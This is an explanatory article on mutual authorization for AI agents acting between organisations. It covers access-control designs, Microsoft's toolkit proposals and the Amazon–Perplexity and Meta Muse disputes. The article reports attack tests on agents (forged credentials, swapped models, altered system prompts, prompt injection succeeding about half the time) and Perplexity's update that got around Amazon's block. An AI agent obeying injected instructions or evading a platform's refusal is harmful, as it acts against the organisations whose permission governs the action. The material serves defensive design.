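# Mutual Authorization for AI Agent Actions Between Organisations

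## What mutual authorization is and what it adds to a one-sided check

Mutual authorization is a form of access control for actions that need something from two organisations. Ordinary access control protects one owner, who writes rules that software checks every request against. Under mutual authorization, each organisation sets its own rules, and the action goes ahead only if both organisations permit it, the software agents on both sides are enabled, and each side's preconditions hold. This has become more important in practice with AI agents, which can act for a company without a person approving each step. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect a company's agents to deal more and more with those of its partners, customers and suppliers.

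For example, a manufacturer's purchasing agent orders parts from a supplier, and the supplier's agent accepts the order. Each company has set limits for its own agent.

| | Manufacturer's rules | Supplier's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The agent may order up to €20,000 | The agent may accept up to €15,000 |
| Delivery | The agent must get delivery within 5 days | Any order above €10,000 needs at least 7 days |

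The order is a joint action, meaning one that needs something from both companies. The manufacturer is the requesting organisation because its agent asks for the action, and the supplier is the performing organisation because its agent would carry it out. Each company has an authorization policy, a set of machine-readable rules on which agents may do what, to what, and under which conditions. An enabled agent is one that its own organisation has registered, has switched on for this kind of action and has not suspended. A precondition is a fact that must be true when the action takes effect and that permission cannot make true, such as the supplier having the parts in stock.

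### The parts of an authorization check

Reid and colleagues define an AI agent by a loop in which a large language model plans a step, acts through the tools available to it, observes the outcome and starts again. Software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back. *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) defines an agent more loosely, as AI-based software that can initiate actions, invoke other services and exchange messages to accomplish tasks. The loop is what matters for authorization, because it means the manufacturer's staff do not know in advance which orders the agent will place, so they have to set limits beforehand and have something enforce them.

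The check should sit outside the language model. Reid and colleagues point out that models are sensitive to small changes in a prompt's wording and lose track of tasks over long contexts. A spending limit that exists only in the agent's instructions is therefore weak protection, and it is weaker still when another company's agent supplies part of the text the model reads.

King and colleagues recommend dividing the check between two components. A policy enforcement point intercepts the request and passes the relevant facts to a policy decision point, which evaluates the rules and returns a decision. The enforcement point then allows or blocks the request. The facts can include the agent's identity, the person or organisation it acts for, the chain of delegation behind the request, the operation, the resource, and circumstances such as the time of day. In the parts order, the relevant facts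 are the value and the delivery time. This split lets a company change a rule in one place and have every gateway follow it. However, an order that travels by a route without an enforcement point is not checked.

Their document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper in the format of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops internet standards. King and colleagues submitted it as individuals in March 2026, and no IETF publication stream had taken it up by July. It expires on 16 September 2026. It is a useful description of the parts but has no authority as a standard.

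The parts order has two decision points and two enforcement points, and nobody is in charge of all four. Federation is the general term for this kind of cooperation between independent organisations under agreed rules, with no common superior. King and colleagues describe the line between the two sides as a domain boundary. Neither side assumes the other's credentials or policy statements are valid until the two have explicitly established trust.

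### What goes missing when only the called side checks

The simplest way to check a request across that boundary is to leave the check to the side that receives it. The supplier's software applies the supplier's policy to the incoming order and answers. Suppose the order is for €9,000 and the supplier offers delivery in nine days. The supplier's policy permits this, so the order goes through, and the manufacturer has bought parts that will arrive four days later than its own rule allows. The supplier's software worked correctly, but it had no access to the manufacturer's five-day limit.

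Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software that enforces security rules on AI agents while they run, had this gap in early 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced the toolkit on 2 April, but by March a project member, imran-siddique, had described its model as "callee-only enforcement" in *feat: cross-organizational federation governance model*. The receiving agent checked the caller's trust score and capabilities. Each agent's identity record had a field for its organisation, but policy enforcement never used it. When an agent under Microsoft's governance called a partner's agent, only the partner enforced rules on personal data. The calling organisation could not add its own constraints, and the two organisations had no protocol for agreeing on a policy.

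The manufacturer can and should check its own agent's orders before they leave. The architecture of King and colleagues has a gateway with an enforcement point on the calling side as well as on the called side. A check on outgoing requests will stop an order for €25,000 because the value is in the request, but it cannot check terms that the supplier adds later. If the delivery date first appears in the supplier's acceptance, and the acceptance makes the order binding, the outgoing check runs too early to catch an unacceptable date. Similarly, a check on outgoing personal data does not control what the recipient does with the data afterwards.

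If two companies check an order separately, each using only what it knows at the time, both checks can pass an order that one company forbids. Mutual authorization prevents this by checking the same final terms against both companies' policies before the action takes effect.

Soon afterwards, on 22 March 2026, ArokyaMatthew, a contributor to the toolkit, offered code for a two-sided check in *feat(governance): cross-organizational federation governance model*. The module evaluates the policies of both the calling and the called organisation, and blocks the interaction if either denies it or if either policy is missing. Engineers call this failing closed, which means refusing when a required answer is missing or late.

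### How it differs from mutual authentication and two-person approval

Mutual authentication is a separate check in which each side proves its identity to the other, typically by showing that it controls a secret cryptographic key. One common method is mutual TLS, in which both ends of an encrypted connection present certificates. King and colleagues require mutual authentication for every interaction across a domain boundary, because without it anyone could send orders in the manufacturer's name. But once it has succeeded, the supplier knows only that the order comes from the manufacturer's agent, not whether that agent may spend €9,000 or accept a nine-day wait. King and colleagues make the same distinction even within a single trust domain, the area that one set of governance rules covers: membership does not make agents trust each other universally, and each interaction needs its own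 authorization.

Developers do confuse the two. The discussion under ArokyaMatthew's contribution includes a commit of 24 March 2026 in which imran-siddique removed another contributor's federation code from the toolkit. That code returned "allow" for every request from a trusted organisation, treating the requester's identity as enough to permit the action. imran-siddique called the default dangerous.

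Two-person approval is also similar to mutual authorization. Many companies separate duties so that no single person can both initiate and approve a consequential action, and Reid and colleagues list this among the existing practices that organisations can extend to AI agents. For example, a buyer at the manufacturer might prepare an order and a finance manager release it. Both people approve the order, but they apply the manufacturer's rules and answer to the same management, which can overrule either of them or change the rule if they disagree. The manufacturer and the supplier have no shared management, so if their rules conflict, the order fails until one of the companies changes its terms or policy. Two approvals at the manufacturer also provide no information about the supplier's limits. A company can easily combine the two practices by making two-person approval a condition in its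 own authorization policy.

### Where the problem arises

Reid and colleagues sort deployments of agents into three tiers, according to the minimum common governance that binds any two agents that interact.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent and can enforce any rules it chooses across the system. If the purchasing department's limits contradict the finance department's, someone in the company can resolve the conflict, so mutual authorization is unnecessary.

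Under federated governance, several organisations take part in a shared framework, either agreed among themselves or set by a mediating party. Each organisation governs only its own agents. A manufacturer and a supplier with a standing contract are one example. Mutual authorization is well suited to this arrangement because the two companies have separate policies and no common superior, but can use their contract to settle how the check will work.

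In open environments, no central body governs the interaction and each side starts from distrust, as when a purchasing agent finds an unknown supplier on the internet. The two companies' rules matter just as much as before, but nobody vouches for the other side's answers. It is not even settled whose permission an agent needs in these environments, and a dispute over shopping agents has already gone to court.

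An organisation can leave singular governance without noticing. Reid and colleagues warn that when a system was built to deal with a human supplier or customer, and that party starts using an agent, the system then contains an agent the organisation does not govern, even though the organisation has changed nothing. A company that runs an order desk for human buyers should therefore check whether some of those buyers are already software agents. Conversely, when an AI vendor runs a company's agent for it, Reid and colleagues treat the two as jointly deploying one agent, so a contract with an outside vendor does not by itself create a second side whose policy needs checking.

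It is less certain how often the problem occurs in practice. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and found that, as of mid-2026, deliberate coordination between agents was rare even inside companies. Outward-facing agents mostly did narrow work under strict guardrails, such as turning submitted documents into structured data or answering customers from a handbook. Consumers' own agents, however, were starting to use companies' customer services. These findings cover only a selection of firms in a fast-moving market, but they suggest that the case for mutual authorization rests, for now, much more on reasoning about future problems than on recorded failures.

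### Microsoft's proposal, ADR 0008

The most detailed public design for such a check is Microsoft's *ADR 0008* (24 April 2026). An architecture decision record, or ADR, is a short document that explains a software project's design choice, the reasons for it and its consequences. This one belongs to the Agent Governance Toolkit and grew out of a discussion in issue 1386 on the project's public tracker. *ADR 0008* does not cite the earlier issue in which imran-siddique described callee-only enforcement, although both deal with the same gap.

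ADR 0008 builds on an earlier record, ADR 0007, which covers identity across organisations. Under ADR 0007, an organisation publishes its public keys at an address tied to its internet domain, and its agents carry short-lived signed tokens that others can verify with those keys. This establishes who an agent is and which organisation it belongs to. In ADR 0008, Microsoft addresses the harder question of whose policies govern the interaction and divides it into five problems.

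1. Precedence. The manufacturer's policy and the supplier's policy both apply to the order, but the toolkit has no mechanism for evaluating them jointly or resolving a conflict.
2. Evidence. Both companies issue attestations, signed statements of what each of them requested, checked or did. No specified method links the two companies' statements about the same order, so an auditor cannot reliably match them.
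3. Changes of policy. Identity tokens expire after 15 minutes, which deals with an agent that has lost its credentials. A supplier that lowers its limit from €15,000 to €12,000 needs something else, because the agent's identity is still perfectly valid.
4. Consent and data. A request can carry data that is subject to rules on its purpose, on the countries where processing may happen and on record-keeping, including the record-keeping duties in Article 12 of the EU's AI Act.
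5. Longer chains. If the manufacturer trusts the supplier and the supplier trusts a haulier, nothing defines what the manufacturer's trust in the haulier should be.

Microsoft offers concrete mechanisms for precedence, evidence and policy changes. For data and longer chains, it fixes only some structural choices and leaves the full specification to later records. On precedence, both policies must independently allow the action. Microsoft also set limits on the design in advance. Evaluation must be deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same answer, and must stay outside the language model's control. It must fit within the 200 milliseconds that the toolkit allows for two agents to establish trust. The design must also work without a shared database or common policy store, which suits companies that want to cooperate without giving their policies to a third party.

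In June 2026, ADR 0008 was still listed as "proposed" in Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records*, the index of the toolkit's decisions. There, "proposed" means under review and "accepted" means implemented. The label is an imperfect guide to what exists, however. ADR 0007 was also listed as proposed, although its identity checks were already in version 3.6.0, dated 12 May 2026, according to Microsoft's *Releases*. The release notes are better evidence, and up to version 4.1.0 of 9 June they mention no policy layer like the one ADR 0008 describes. Microsoft lists the central component, a "PolicyFederationProvider", as follow-up work.

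ArokyaMatthew's module was the closest thing to working code and came with 49 tests. Reviewer imran-siddique praised the two-sided design but held back the merge, partly because a corrupt or unreadable policy file would crash the file-based store and none of the tests covered that store. Five automated checks later failed, and imran-siddique asked for more work. As of June 2026, a team could install the public preview of the toolkit's cross-organisation identity layer but would have had to write its own policy layer.

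## Deciding whose permission an action needs

Mutual authorization checks an action against two organisations' policies, so a designer first has to identify those organisations and determine whether anyone else can refuse the action. Four kinds of party usually have a stake in an action, though not all of them have a right to stop it: the user who instructs the agent, the organisation that runs the agent, the owner of the resource the agent uses, and the people whose data the action touches.

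### Listing the required permissions

An action requires a party's permission if that party controls something the action uses, or if a law or contract gives it a right to refuse. The action does not need permission from a party that merely gains or loses from it. For example, when the manufacturer orders parts from the supplier, a rival supplier loses a sale but cannot veto the order.

A designer can separate the two by working through the action in four steps.

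1. List everything the action uses or changes, including money, accounts, computers, goods, personal data and legal commitments.
2. For each item, name the party that controls it and the basis of that control, such as ownership, a contract, a statute or a manager's authority.
3. Ask what happens if that party says no. If the others must then stop, the action requires its permission. If they may lawfully carry on, the party has only an affected interest.
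4. Check whether someone else has already given permission on the party's behalf, and whether that person had the power to give it.

The fourth step needs the most care, because people can pass on only the permissions they hold. A buyer who can approve up to €5,000 cannot authorise a €9,000 order by giving the job to an agent, even if the agent's own limit is €20,000.

For the parts order, the list might look like this.

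| Party | What it controls | Does the order require its permission? |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer who instructs the agent | The instruction, up to the buyer's own spending limit | Yes, as a condition in the manufacturer's policy |
| Manufacturer | The agent, the account and the money | Yes |
| Supplier | The parts and the ordering system | Yes |
| Engineer named on the delivery note | Some rights over personal data | It depends on the legal ground for using the data |
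| Rival supplier | Nothing that the order uses | No |

The engineer's entry is the least obvious because the manufacturer may be able to share the engineer's name and phone number without asking. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data. If the manufacturer doesn't rely on consent, the check has to confirm that another ground applies. If it does, the consent covers only the use the engineer agreed to.

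In a lawsuit from November 2026, users of Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, allege that Perplexity recorded the address of every site they visited, even after they had switched off the setting that allowed it (CNA, *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*). Perplexity had not responded when the report appeared. If the allegation is right, those users had agreed to use the browser but refused one use of their data. A designer should therefore list permissions by use as well as by person.

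Sometimes the parties disagree about whether a particular permission is needed. The best-documented dispute of this kind, which also involves Comet, is about whether a shopping agent needs the shop's permission as well as the customer's.

### The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet has an optional AI agent called the Assistant, which can log into a user's Amazon account, look for products and place orders. Amazon alleges in its complaint that it told Perplexity that agents must act transparently in its store and that Comet had no permission to operate there (PPC Land, *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*). On 19 August 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' private accounts. According to the complaint, Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got around it. Amazon (2025) sent a cease-and-desist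 letter on 31 October and sued in November.

Amazon relied on the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which is mainly an anti-hacking statute, and California's equivalent, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's servers without authorization, or went beyond the access it had, and by doing so obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in damage.

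The case came to depend on how Comet works. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) gives the details, which amount to a loop:

1. The user asks the Assistant to find an item on Amazon.
2. The browser, which runs on the user's own computer, fetches a page from Amazon's servers and displays it.
3. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
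4. Perplexity's servers send back instructions on what to do next.
5. The Assistant carries out the instructions in the browser, which contacts Amazon again if it needs another page.

Perplexity's servers therefore choose the steps, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

### The March injunction and the August reversal

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in Northern California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the Assistant out of Amazon's store during the case. As Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains, she found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, whether or not users had let the Assistant into their accounts. On this view, the action required both the user's permission and Amazon's, and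 Perplexity had only the user's. She still considered the question close.

*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) set a precedent for requiring both the user's and the platform's permission. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users have consented to it. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) discusses that ruling as background to Perplexity's appeal.

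Perplexity argued on appeal that its computers had never entered Amazon's. It also argued that any intent to enter password-protected areas, such as the checkout page, belonged to the user who had given the instruction. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers actively directed the Assistant through those areas.

On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction against Perplexity (No. 26-1444). It held that the user accesses Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves amount to access by Perplexity. The Assistant could not be the party that gained access either, because the statute applies to persons and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (court opinion, quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The California claim failed for the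 same reason. Although the California law also covers causing access, the court found that the user was the person responsible.

The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. The CFAA applies in both criminal and civil cases, so a broad reading in Amazon's civil suit could have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access.

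The Ninth Circuit decided only that Perplexity was unlikely to have entered Amazon's computers, because it found that the party using them was the customer. The court therefore stopped at the second of the four steps. As the law firm ZwillGen points out, it never reached the question of whether Perplexity had acted without authorization. It also did not hold that a user's permission is enough. It distinguished *Power Ventures* without overruling it, so a platform can still revoke the access of a company that enters its computers.

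The result therefore depends on a product's design. WSGR Data Advisor advises companies that run agents to avoid connecting their own systems directly to the sites their agents visit. The legal-technology company HaystackID notes that the court accepted that more autonomous designs could present different facts. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and commented on McCarthy's article, expects courts to look more closely at what providers do to help their users. Nobody yet knows how much a provider must do before it becomes the responsible party.

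### What the court left open

The ruling concerned a preliminary injunction, so the judges assessed who was likely to win, and the case returned to the district court. They said they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and limited their holding to the meaning of "access" on the record before them. Several other claims remain available. WSGR Data Advisor lists trespass to chattels (interference with someone's property, here a server), tortious interference, and circumvention of technical protections under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act.

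Contract is the most relevant of these grounds for a designer. In a footnote, the court said its decision did not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service for users. A customer who sends an agent into the store might therefore breach those terms even though Perplexity has probably not broken the CFAA. The judges did not decide whether Amazon could also bring a contract claim against the company behind the agent.

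They did not require Amazon to admit the Assistant either. Vacating the injunction removed an order against Perplexity but left Amazon free to try to block the Assistant. Whether Perplexity may lawfully get around such a block is a separate question.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, FindLaw reports. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint, which Constantin (2026) describes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* as relying on contract law. Constantin also reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court by telling the judges something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If Amazon can prove this, it could matter a great deal, because the August ruling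 rested on the technical record.

Amazon has lost its injunction, but its case continues. At a hearing on 20 November, the district judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December the judge had trimmed the amended lawsuit but let Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

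### Whether a platform may refuse an agent

Amazon says that an application that buys things for customers should operate openly and "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". Its spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which deal with restaurants business to business. In its 2025 letter, Amazon also objected to Comet specifically. It said that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for data security, and that Perplexity deliberately kept Amazon from identifying the agent. It added that Comet made shopping worse, for example by not offering to add a product to an existing delivery.

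Perplexity answers that people have a right to choose whatever AI they want. It also describes the lawsuit as Amazon's attempt to block Comet because agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on Amazon's site (quoted in The Indian Express, *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*).

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported Perplexity in court with its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). The Firefox developer Mozilla, the AI research group EleutherAI and two other organisations joined the brief. EFF argues that users operate the Assistant and that large companies too often use the CFAA to bully makers of helpful tools. In a separate brief, described in Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), the Knight Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union warned that Amazon's reading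 of the law would also discourage journalism and research in the public interest.

Much of the disagreement is about whether an agent is more like a customer's browser or a company that resells a shop's goods or takes orders for it. A shop does not normally approve its customers' browsers, but it does choose which companies sell on its behalf or resell its goods. The Assistant resembles both, because it runs in a browser on the customer's computer but a company's servers control what it clicks.

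The four steps help sort Amazon's objections. Amazon controls its servers and customer accounts, which is a plausible basis for requiring its permission, and its complaints about passwords and hidden identity relate to that control. Lost advertising is an affected interest. It may explain why Amazon refuses agents, but would not by itself give Amazon a right to refuse them.

Goldman warns that if websites can create legal barriers simply by writing terms, people could face serious liability for not checking whether they may visit each site. Goldman also notes that Amazon made its wishes very clear, and that server operators need some power to exclude visitors in order to fend off attacks, but expects operators to claim more power than the law gives them.

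### Amazon's block on Meta's Muse

Six weeks after the August ruling, Amazon blocked another company's agent. Meta had launched Muse, a personal agent that can fill out forms, send emails and shop, on 8 September 2026. Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking the agent on the evening of 20 September. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a warning that an unauthorised agent was violating the Amazon Conditions of Use they had agreed to.

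Amazon's refusal was partly contractual and partly technical. The section on agents in its Conditions of Use covers software or services that take "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for someone else, according to PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it*. SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace* explains that agents must include identifying text in their HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to ask for pages. Amazon says Muse did not do this. Such text is weak evidence of whose agent is making a request, since any software can copy it or leave it out. A signed credential is better proof.

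Amazon also says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had already said in its launch announcement that passwords go into secure storage so that Muse can use them without seeing them. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* adds that Muse asks users to confirm sensitive actions and that a monitoring agent called Sentinel approves whatever it sends online. These measures protect the user and help to establish that the user agreed to a purchase, but the dispute is over Amazon's permission, which they do not obtain.

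The ruling for Perplexity may not protect Meta's Muse. The fact that helped Perplexity most was that its own computers did not contact Amazon directly. Digital Trends reports that Muse runs inside a secure virtual machine, a software-based computer isolated from others. If that machine is on Meta's servers, Meta's computers contact Amazon directly. Meta and Amazon were still talking in September, and Amazon would not comment on possible legal action.

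Amazon says that its own shopping agent identifies itself when it shops on other companies' sites and that brands can opt out. A brand that has said nothing is therefore included, whereas a check that fails closed would treat its silence as a refusal. Two companies that both claim to respect each other's decisions can still disagree about what silence means, so a designer has to settle this in advance.

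### Where the second permission can come from

After the August ruling, a company that owns a resource cannot count on a computer-access statute to enforce its refusal of access. Amazon told Perplexity to stay out, but the appeals court found that Perplexity had probably not broken the CFAA. The ruling binds only federal courts in the Ninth Circuit's territory, so the answer may differ in other US courts and under other countries' laws.

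The agent's side cannot safely rely on the ruling either. The manufacturer's purchasing agent would typically run on the manufacturer's own servers and connect directly to the supplier's ordering system. The manufacturer would be both the user and the operator, so it would struggle to argue that somebody else had accessed the supplier's computers. It would need the supplier's authorization, most obviously through the contract between them.

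That contract can say whether agents may place orders, which interface they must use, how they must identify themselves, and who can withdraw the permission. It should also say whether agents may take actions it does not mention. A website's terms of service are a weaker substitute because they bind the customers who accept them, but it is less clear that they bind the agent's vendor. If the manufacturer uses a vendor's agent, the supplier may want the vendor to accept the terms as well.

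Agreements still need technical checks, because a contract gives the supplier a claim after a breach but does not stop the order. Amazon's experience in August 2025 suggests that trying to recognise unwanted agents works poorly, since by its own account its barrier lasted less than a day. A supplier with known partners can do better by giving agents a separate interface and accepting only those it has registered. This works less well for a shop open to the public, because agents can use the same pages as human customers, and tighter checks on those pages will inconvenience the humans too.

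Between companies, it is safer to treat a disputed permission as required until the contract settles the matter. If the supplier has said it does not accept orders from agents, the manufacturer's check should return a refusal, even if a lawyer thinks a court would allow the order. The same rule is harder to defend for consumer tools, because it would give every website a veto over its visitors' software, which EFF and Mozilla went to court to oppose.

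## Specifying the action, the agents allowed to take part and the preconditions

A contract between the manufacturer and the supplier can allow registered agents to place orders. The two companies' software must recognise those agents, work out exactly what a message requests, and check whether the supplier can fill the order. Even well-written policies produce a useless result if the request comes from an impostor or if the two companies interpret the order differently.

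### Genuine agents and enabled agents

An agent proves that it is genuine with a pair of cryptographic keys. It signs each request with a private key that it never discloses, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. To show that the agent belongs to it, the manufacturer issues a credential containing the agent's public key and signs it with an organisational key that the supplier already trusts. The supplier then only needs to store one key per partner instead of one per agent. For mutual authentication, the supplier's agent proves itself to the manufacturer in the same way.

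An agent may hold a valid credential issued last month even though the manufacturer suspended it this morning. If credentials are short-lived, the manufacturer can stop renewing them, but the supplier may keep accepting the last one until it expires. With the 15-minute tokens in Microsoft's toolkit, a suspended agent could keep working for up to 15 minutes. The supplier can block the agent sooner by checking a revocation list, which names cancelled credentials, before every order. If the supplier cannot reach the list, a check that fails closed must refuse the order.

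An agent that may only ask about stock and one that may place orders can both hold valid credentials, so each organisation also needs a record of what its agents are allowed to do. AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds identity and discovery tools for agents, describes one such record in *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*. Its policies specify which tools each calling service may use, whether to allow or deny each call, and whether a person must approve it. The software evaluates the policy on each call, so a change can take effect on the next call even if the agent's token is still valid.

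Registering agents takes a lot of work when a company has many partners. Under OAuth, the standard that most applications use to give each other limited access, somebody usually registers each agent with each partner and exchanges a secret. A company with 10 agents and 30 partners would need 300 registrations. AGNTCY points to an IETF draft that avoids this by using a web address as the agent's identifier. The partner fetches the agent's details and public keys from that address. This shows who controls the address, but the partner must still decide whether to trust that organisation.

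### Agent Trust Infrastructure

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) combines most of these parts in one design and tests it against attacks. Each organisation issues signed certificates to its agents through its own certificate authority, which has no higher authority above it. Before their agents interact, two organisations exchange only the public keys of their certificate authorities.

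A request then goes through these steps:

1. The requesting organisation's agent signs the request and attaches its certificate, which gives the agent's identifier, organisation, role and validity period.
2. *Identity.* The receiving organisation's software verifies the signature. The agent's identifier is a hash, or digital fingerprint, of its public key, so an agent cannot pick another agent's identifier.
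3. *Trust.* The software confirms that an authority it recognises signed the certificate, that the certificate is still valid, and that neither the agent nor its organisation has been revoked. It also checks that the authority belongs to the organisation named in the certificate. The supplier's authority therefore cannot vouch for an agent of the manufacturer.
4. *Attestation.* The software compares an agent's language model, tools and system prompt (its standing instructions) with the approved versions.
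5. *Policy.* The software checks every database read and write that the receiving agent makes. A request from another organisation may read records but never change them.
6. *Accountability.* The software adds a signed entry to a log for each action it allows.

In the experiments, the attestation step checked the receiving organisation's own agent. The released software can also check the calling agent. The caller's certificate authority can write the approved configuration into the agent's identity token, and each request must then carry a signed report of what the agent is running. This would let the supplier detect that someone had replaced the model behind the manufacturer's purchasing agent, even if the agent's key and certificate had not changed. However, the report comes from the computer that runs the agent, so an attacker who controls that computer can falsify it.

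Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organisations, each with five agents doing university office work such as admissions and financial aid. The attack tests used two of these organisations and ran 14 kinds of attack on five language models, with five wordings and three repetitions of each. A panel of five models judged whether each attack had been stopped. With no defences, 43% of attacks failed, mostly because the agent's own model refused to cooperate. With all the blocking checks on, 84% failed. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often with the checks as without them (92% against 91%), and the checks took about 174 microseconds per request.

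The gains differed a lot between attacks:

| Attack | Check aimed at it | Stopped before adding the check | Stopped after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no credentials | Identity | 20% | 100% |
| Certificate from an unrecognised authority | Trust | 56% | 100% |
| Compromised partner organisation | Trust | 37% | 93% |
| Agent's language model swapped | Attestation | 0% | 100% |
| Agent's system prompt altered | Attestation | 27% | 100% |
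| One organisation tells another to change its records | Policy | 16% | 71% |
| Resubmission of a completed transaction | Policy | 15% | 75% |

These numbers are good evidence that the checks work as designed, but weaker evidence about a real deployment. All eight organisations ran inside one computer process, and no signature crossed a network. For three of the attacks, including the altered prompt, Nguyen and Husain measured only the first and the decisive configuration and inferred the results for the others. Without those three attacks, the overall rise was from 40% to 80%. They tested revoking a whole partner but not a single agent, which is the case that matters most for suspension. The results come from the testbed, so they are little evidence of how well the released software checks the calling agent.

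Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, succeeded about half the time with or without the checks. A purchasing agent can therefore be genuine, enabled and correctly configured and still place an order that nobody at the manufacturer wants. This is one reason to also check each order against the manufacturer's own policy. Agent Trust Infrastructure does not do this. It establishes who is calling and then applies the receiving organisation's rules.

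The supplier's rule against outside changes would also block the parts order, because accepting an order adds a record to its system. The supplier would need a narrower rule that makes an exception for orders, and its software can apply that exception only if it can identify a request as an order.

### Cross App Access

Cross App Access gives the requesting company more control over its agents' connections. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) defines it as an extension of OAuth. Cross App Access relies on the company's identity provider, the service that handles its employees' logins. An IETF working group has adopted the draft, but its details can still change.

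Suppose the manufacturer's agent needs data from a logistics tool run by an outside vendor. The sequence is:

1. An employee signs in to the agent through the manufacturer's identity provider.
2. The agent asks the identity provider for access to the tool on the employee's behalf.
3. The identity provider applies rules set by the manufacturer's administrators. It may grant the request, reduce it or refuse.
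4. If it agrees, it signs a grant naming the employee, the agent's application, the vendor's authorization server and the permitted access.
5. The agent presents this grant to the vendor's server, which verifies it and applies the vendor's own policy. The vendor can also reduce the access or refuse.
6. The vendor's server issues an access token, and the agent uses it to call the tool.

Both companies therefore have to agree before the agent gets access, which makes this closer to mutual authorization than Agent Trust Infrastructure is. But they usually agree to a type of access for a period of time. In the draft's example with an AI agent, the permissions are only read and write. The supplier could not tell from a token with write permission whether the manufacturer accepts a nine-day delivery. The draft also allows more structured details, which could include such terms if both companies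 defined them.

The method also requires the vendor's server to already trust the manufacturer's identity provider for employee logins. That is common for business software, but a parts supplier whose customers have ordinary accounts on its website would have to set it up first. The draft also does not specify how a grant should identify the agent, as distinct from the employee and the application. If one application runs several agents, the supplier may not know which of them is acting.

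Suspension can also be slow. In the examples of Parecki and colleagues, the grant lasts 300 seconds but the access token lasts one day (86,400 seconds). If an administrator suspends the agent just after it gets a token, the agent can't get new grants, but it might keep its access until the next day unless the vendor cancels the token. SC Media calls this an unsolved problem because the application sets the token's lifetime and the company's identity provider cannot.

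Cross App Access is already in commercial use. Okta, the identity company that led its initial design, added it to its standard sign-on product on 24 August (Okta, 2026). Okta lists agents in the same directory as employees. For its integration with Anthropic's Claude, Okta says administrators can limit connections by group or role and revoke access when an agent is retired. Wider controls, including a kill switch, require a separate subscription. A company that relies on a partner to suspend agents should therefore ask which controls the partner has and how long they take to work.

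### Naming the action

Once the supplier knows which agent is asking, both companies need the same description of what it wants. "Order some parts" is too vague, because the manufacturer's policy depends on the price and delivery time, and the supplier's does too. A usable description of the order might look like this:

| Field | Value | Ambiguity it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Place a purchase order | Whether the message is an order or a request for a quote |
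| Resource | 300 units of part 4471 | Which goods, and how many |
| Amount | €9,000, excluding VAT | Whether tax counts towards the spending limits |
| Delivery | Within 4 calendar days of acceptance | When the clock starts and whether weekends count |
| Purpose | Production stock, from an agreed list | Whether rules on resale or export apply |
| Expiry | 8 December, 15:00 UTC | How long the supplier has to accept |

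This expiry applies to the order. The agent's credential has a separate expiry, and neither may have passed when the order takes effect.

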